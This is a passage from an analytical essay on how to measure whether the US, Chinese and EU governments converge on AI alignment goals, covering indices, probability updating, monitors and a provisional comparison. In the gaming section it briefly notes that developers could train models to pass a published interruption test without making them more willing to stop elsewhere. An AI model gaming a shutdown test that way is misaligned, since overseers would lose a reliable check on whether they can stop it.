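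Weighting the goals doesn't help, because the result then depends on the weights someone chooses. If control counts double, the average falls from 5.2 to 4.6, and the governments seem to be converging. But if strategy counts double, it rises from 4.8 to 5.4, and they seem to be diverging.

Real indices have the same difficulty. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) subtracts points from governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring, but acknowledges that a country engaged in serious violations "may still score relatively well" on other parts of governance.

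### Updating a probability

For each goal, the analyst can express the judgement as a probability and revise it when evidence arrives. In an invented example, an analyst starts at a 30 percent chance that two governments share the control goal, or odds of 3 to 7. The governments then issue a joint statement in favour of human control. The analyst thinks they had a 60 percent chance of doing so if they share the goal and a 50 percent chance if they don't, because signing requires so little of them. The statement is therefore 1.2 times as likely if they share the goal as if they don't. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 gives 3.6 to 7, or a probability of about 34 percent.

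Later the two governments' institutes run a joint shutdown test and exchange the data. This is risky, since the data could expose a weakness in a national company's model, so governments that don't share the goal are less likely to do it. The analyst puts the chance of this happening at 20 percent if the governments share the goal and 5 percent if they don't. Multiplying the earlier odds by 4 gives 14.4 to 7, or a probability of about 67 percent that they share the goal.

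The absence of a joint test is also evidence. If the institutes had run no joint test, the analyst should have multiplied the odds by 80/95, or about 0.84, lowering her estimate from 34 to 30 percent. A year with a joint statement but no joint test would therefore leave her estimate where it began. People who update only on events that make the news will tend to overestimate agreement, because governments publicise what they sign and rarely announce that they decided not to hold a test.

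The result depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same statement and the same test, an analyst who began at 15 percent would end at 46 percent, and one who began at 50 percent would end at 83 percent. Publishing the result for several starting probabilities is better than defending one.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely once we know whether the governments share the goal. Suppose the institutes run a second joint test a month later under the same agreement. Multiplying by 4 again would raise the estimate to 89 percent. But both tests come from the same decision to cooperate, so after the first, a second was likely anyway, perhaps 90 percent likely if the governments share the goal and 75 percent if they don't. The ratio for the second test is then 90/75, or 1.2, and the estimate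 rises only to 71 percent.

Most indicators of alignment goals are correlated in this way. A leader's speech, a ministry's guidance and a sentence in a joint text may all follow from one instruction inside a government. The analyst can group evidence with a common cause and give each group a single ratio, or ask how surprising each new item would be, given what is already in the log.

A rise from 30 to 67 percent also doesn't mean that the governments have converged. The rise reflects what the analyst has learned, and the governments may have shared the goal all along. To judge convergence, she has to estimate their positions at both the baseline and the later date, using everything she now knows.

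### Early signs of divergence

Governments seldom announce that they no longer share an aim. The first signs are usually administrative, and most have an innocent explanation, so the analyst should look for evidence that would rule out that explanation before lowering the estimate by much.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| A government redefines a term it shares with others | New branding, or a lawyer tidying up the text | Officials use the new definition to exempt a system that the old one covered |
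| A government narrows its safety institute's remit | Another agency has taken over the work | A year later no agency has staff or money for it |
| An institute withdraws from joint tests | It is short of staff | It turns down an offer of staff and funding, or runs the same tests alone and withholds the results |
| A government doesn't report an incident to its partner | It didn't know, or the incident was too small | Records show that officials knew of an incident above the agreed threshold |
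| A binding duty becomes voluntary | A different law already covers it | Companies stop complying and nobody can make them |

The American centre's new remit in 2025 shows why the second column matters. The US government later assigned classified hacking tests to its security agencies, moving some of its work on harm prevention there. An analyst would still have to find out whether any of these agencies tests models for resistance to shutdown.

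Unreported incidents can't yet count against either side of the US-China channel for AI incidents, because there is no threshold for reporting them. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, says the White House gave no date for the channel to start working and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. If the two governments keep talking for a year without setting a threshold, that would be a small sign that they want the channel mainly for show.

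### What existing monitors can detect

The OECD's database of national AI policies has the widest coverage of official policy, with over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, including China and the United States. Governments supply much of the content themselves, through officials whom each country can appoint to submit its policies and edit its past answers. According to the 2023 guidance, the survey asks about budgets and whether a policy has been evaluated, which can help an analyst find evidence of revealed aims. The database can therefore show that a government has started a programme, but it is unlikely to show what a government would rather not mention. None of the survey's three main questions concerns keeping AI under human control.

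The Hiroshima Process, which Japan launched during its G7 presidency in 2023, has a code of conduct for AI developers and a framework for reporting on how they follow it. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, none of them from a Chinese organisation. The organisations that have reported include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that an organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they don't verify the answers.

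Comparing a company's successive reports could show that it has stopped describing a safeguard, and missing reports are easy to spot. The OECD (2026) lists the French developer Mistral AI among the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use a new version of the framework, but no report from Mistral had appeared by 19 November. All of this evidence is about companies and is only indirectly relevant to governments' aims, for example if a government starts to require the reports.

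The process also has a Friends Group of more than 50 countries and regions. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, Callegari and Alaamer praise it as common ground and write that governments' routes differ, "but the goal is shared". The goal they name is a trustworthy ecosystem in which innovation and responsibility support each other. A government could endorse that while holding any of the four alignment goals.

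UNESCO's readiness assessments examine whether a country has the means to carry out the ethical principles it has adopted. They cover nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). UNESCO works with the government it is assessing. For example, it produced its Indian report with the national IT ministry after consulting more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). The assessments can help to distinguish a government that doesn't care about AI safety from one that lacks the means to pursue it. They are less useful for detecting bad faith, since the government helps to write them.

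The AGILE Index, from research institutes in Beijing, scores 40 countries on 43 indicators and averages the results into one number (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*). China and the United States are both in the top tier, which means that they both have a lot of AI and a lot of AI policy, not that they want the same things.

The index is particularly unsuitable for measuring convergence. Zeng and colleagues standardise a set of scores by subtracting the average for all countries, dividing by the spread, multiplying by 25 and adding 50. If the spread is 10, a country with a raw score of 60 gets 50 when the average is 60, and 75 when the average is 50. A country's score can therefore rise because the index has added weaker countries, and the index grew from 14 countries to 40 between its first two editions. Standardising also makes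 the spread about the same in each edition, which would hide sigma-convergence, a fall in the spread. Zeng and colleagues skip this step for some scores, but a reader would need the raw data to see a trend.

The index's compilers attribute America's fall from first place to second mainly to its more lenient approach to AI law, including the repeal of Biden's order. That change is real, and the index detected it. But their scoring rules still cite the United States as an example of a country that earns full marks for a general AI law. They may have forgotten to update the example. Readers can notice the problem only because the compilers published their rules.

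Counting the texts that mention AI safety can overstate progress, because officials may mention a risk without giving it much priority. Several newsletters cover Chinese AI safety policy in enough detail to show the difference. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of advanced AI, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements, and that new guidelines on AI emergencies mention the risks of frontier models only briefly.

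The trackers have their own biases and gaps. The consultancy Concordia AI publishes *AI Safety in China* but also helped write the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework, so it isn't an independent judge of that framework. *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduces a second newsletter, from Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that exists to promote international cooperation on extreme AI risks. Both organisations may notice signs of agreement more readily than a think tank hostile to Beijing would. *ChinAI #343* translates a Chinese state research academy's report on AI safety that the newsletter's readers had voted for, so a document may go untranslated only because it didn't interest them.

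### Who could run a monitor that rivals would trust

None of these organisations is an obvious choice to judge the United States and China. China is not a member of the OECD, and the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel. American officials would probably distrust the AGILE Index, which has Chinese state funding and ranks China first. Chinese officials would similarly object to the Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index, which Yoder and Randolph (2025) work on, because it measures countries against democratic values that the Communist Party doesn't accept.

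The two governments don't have natural counterparts for the job either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies involved in governing frontier AI, none of them clearly responsible for model evaluation, and finds that Beijing also lacks a clearly empowered evaluator. China's association of safety bodies has well-connected members, including Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They could carry a monitor's findings to Chinese leaders, but American readers might doubt that they would publish anything that embarrassed those leaders.

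In the views that aisafetychina collected, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone. Any monitor would therefore need a framework that the United States did not define alone. Another contributor, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, suggests that the two countries discuss terminology and run joint or parallel exercises.

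A monitor could follow both suggestions by pairing a Chinese university with an American one. The two teams would write the coding rules together, then each would independently code both governments' documents. A third team, from a country such as Singapore, would check the archive and publish every disagreement without settling it. (Singapore has signed the Call for Control, so it isn't entirely neutral.) Readers would learn something if the Chinese team saw a control goal in an American text and the American team didn't. The monitor could start with public documents and wouldn't need either government's permission. However, the Chinese team might come under pressure over what it published about Beijing, and the American team could lose federal grants. The teams would need official help only for joint tests and information about incidents.

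### How governments might game it

Publishing the coding rules lets critics check the coding, but it also shows governments which signs of agreement to imitate. The AGILE Index gives a national strategy 100 points on one indicator if it specifically addresses ethical risks and values, and none if it doesn't, so one well-chosen section is enough for full marks. A government that submits its own policies to a database can split one programme into five entries. Governments can found an institute and leave it without staff, agree to joint tests on harmless questions, or tighten a rule before the coding date and relax it afterwards. Developers could train their models to pass a published interruption test without making them more likely to stop in other situations.

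Monitors can make it harder for governments to fake convergence by publishing the coding rules but keeping the test tasks secret until the round is over. They can pick the coding date at random within each half-year and count a new rule in full only if it is still in force at the next round. They can also look at what an institute spends and publishes, which is harder to fake than its existence.

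Governments may also pretend to disagree. A government that wants human control for its own reasons could withhold its consent, hoping to get chips or tariff cuts in return. A leader may play down cooperation in front of voters. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters, on the day the two governments announced the channel, that America is "not going to be putting on brakes". Coders who relied on speeches would record that refusal and miss the agreement to set up the channel.

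### The United States and China, and the United States and the EU

The table gives a trial reading for November 2023 to late November 2026. The entries are provisional because they are open to reasonable dispute and nobody has yet coded the evidence independently.

| Goal | US and China now | Change since 2023 | US and EU now | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Weak agreement, mostly on military decisions | Unclear | Partial agreement | Probably further apart |
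| Harm prevention | Moderate agreement on cyberattacks and misuse | Somewhat closer | Strong agreement | Little change |
| Value content | Far apart | Little change | Partial agreement | Further apart |
| Strategic | In conflict | Conflict has grown | Partly in conflict | Conflict has grown |

China's position on control has become clearer since Bletchley, as TC260 has given more attention to systems that people can't stop in each edition of its framework. The American position moved away from control in 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and the government changed its safety institute's remit. It moved part of the way back in 2026 with the White House Accord and the Shenzhen talks. The two governments are therefore probably closer on control than in February 2025, but not clearly closer than in November 2023.

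The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions adds only a little evidence of convergence. It rests on Scott Bessent's account, and TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The US and Chinese governments have reported no joint test with exchanged data, and Trump told reporters in September, "I'm not looking to open it up." With the invented ratios from the probability example, a weak statement and no joint test would leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

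Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent predicted an exchange of testing methods but warned that the two sides' approaches "will not always converge" (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). An actual exchange would be the best reason so far to raise the estimate.

On harm prevention, the American and Chinese governments now both name cyberattacks in their main texts and have agreed on an incident channel, which they didn't have in 2023. Bessent's wish to keep powerful models away from non-state actors also matches what Xiao Qian has written about hacking and biological weapons. This evidence supports only "somewhat closer" because each government's worries, including American worries about foreign hackers, are partly about the other.

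Value content has changed least. China has required AI to follow its core socialist values since 2023, and no American administration has wanted anything similar. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes European tests in which Chinese models gave distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the differences extend beyond China's domestic politics. Strategic conflict has grown with each new restriction on chips and rare earths, although the suspensions during the trade truce show that both governments will sometimes negotiate to reduce some of it.

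The United States and the European Union started much closer together. Biden's order had a section on equity and civil rights that a European official could have accepted without much trouble. Trump's order of July 2025 calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma, while the EU's AI Act treats protection from discrimination as a fundamental right. Both governments still oppose discrimination by race or sex, so they disagree about what fairness requires, which is a much narrower dispute than either has with China over political speech.

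The EU now imposes legal duties for the most capable models, and its code of practice covers loss of control. Von der Leyen has also signed the Call for Control. The White House relies on a voluntary accord and has rejected international oversight. The rules have clearly diverged, but the aims may have diverged less, since Trump objected to regulators and international schemes. A coder also has to decide who speaks for the EU, because the reported signatories of the November text in Paris include three member states but not the European Commission.

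Harm prevention is the most stable part of the relationship. Both sides belong to the international network that runs joint tests, and both worry about hacking and biological weapons. The United States was not among the named participants in the third round, which may be an early sign of divergence, though the centre's small staff could well explain this. The strategic conflict is newer, and the June suspension probably made it worse.

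The two readings don't match the usual division between democracies and autocracies. The EU's and China's official texts on control are now closer to each other than either is to the White House's, since both list loss of control as a separate danger and Trump's two orders don't mention it. But the EU and Chinese texts have different legal force, and the EU and China disagree about almost everything else an AI system should do.
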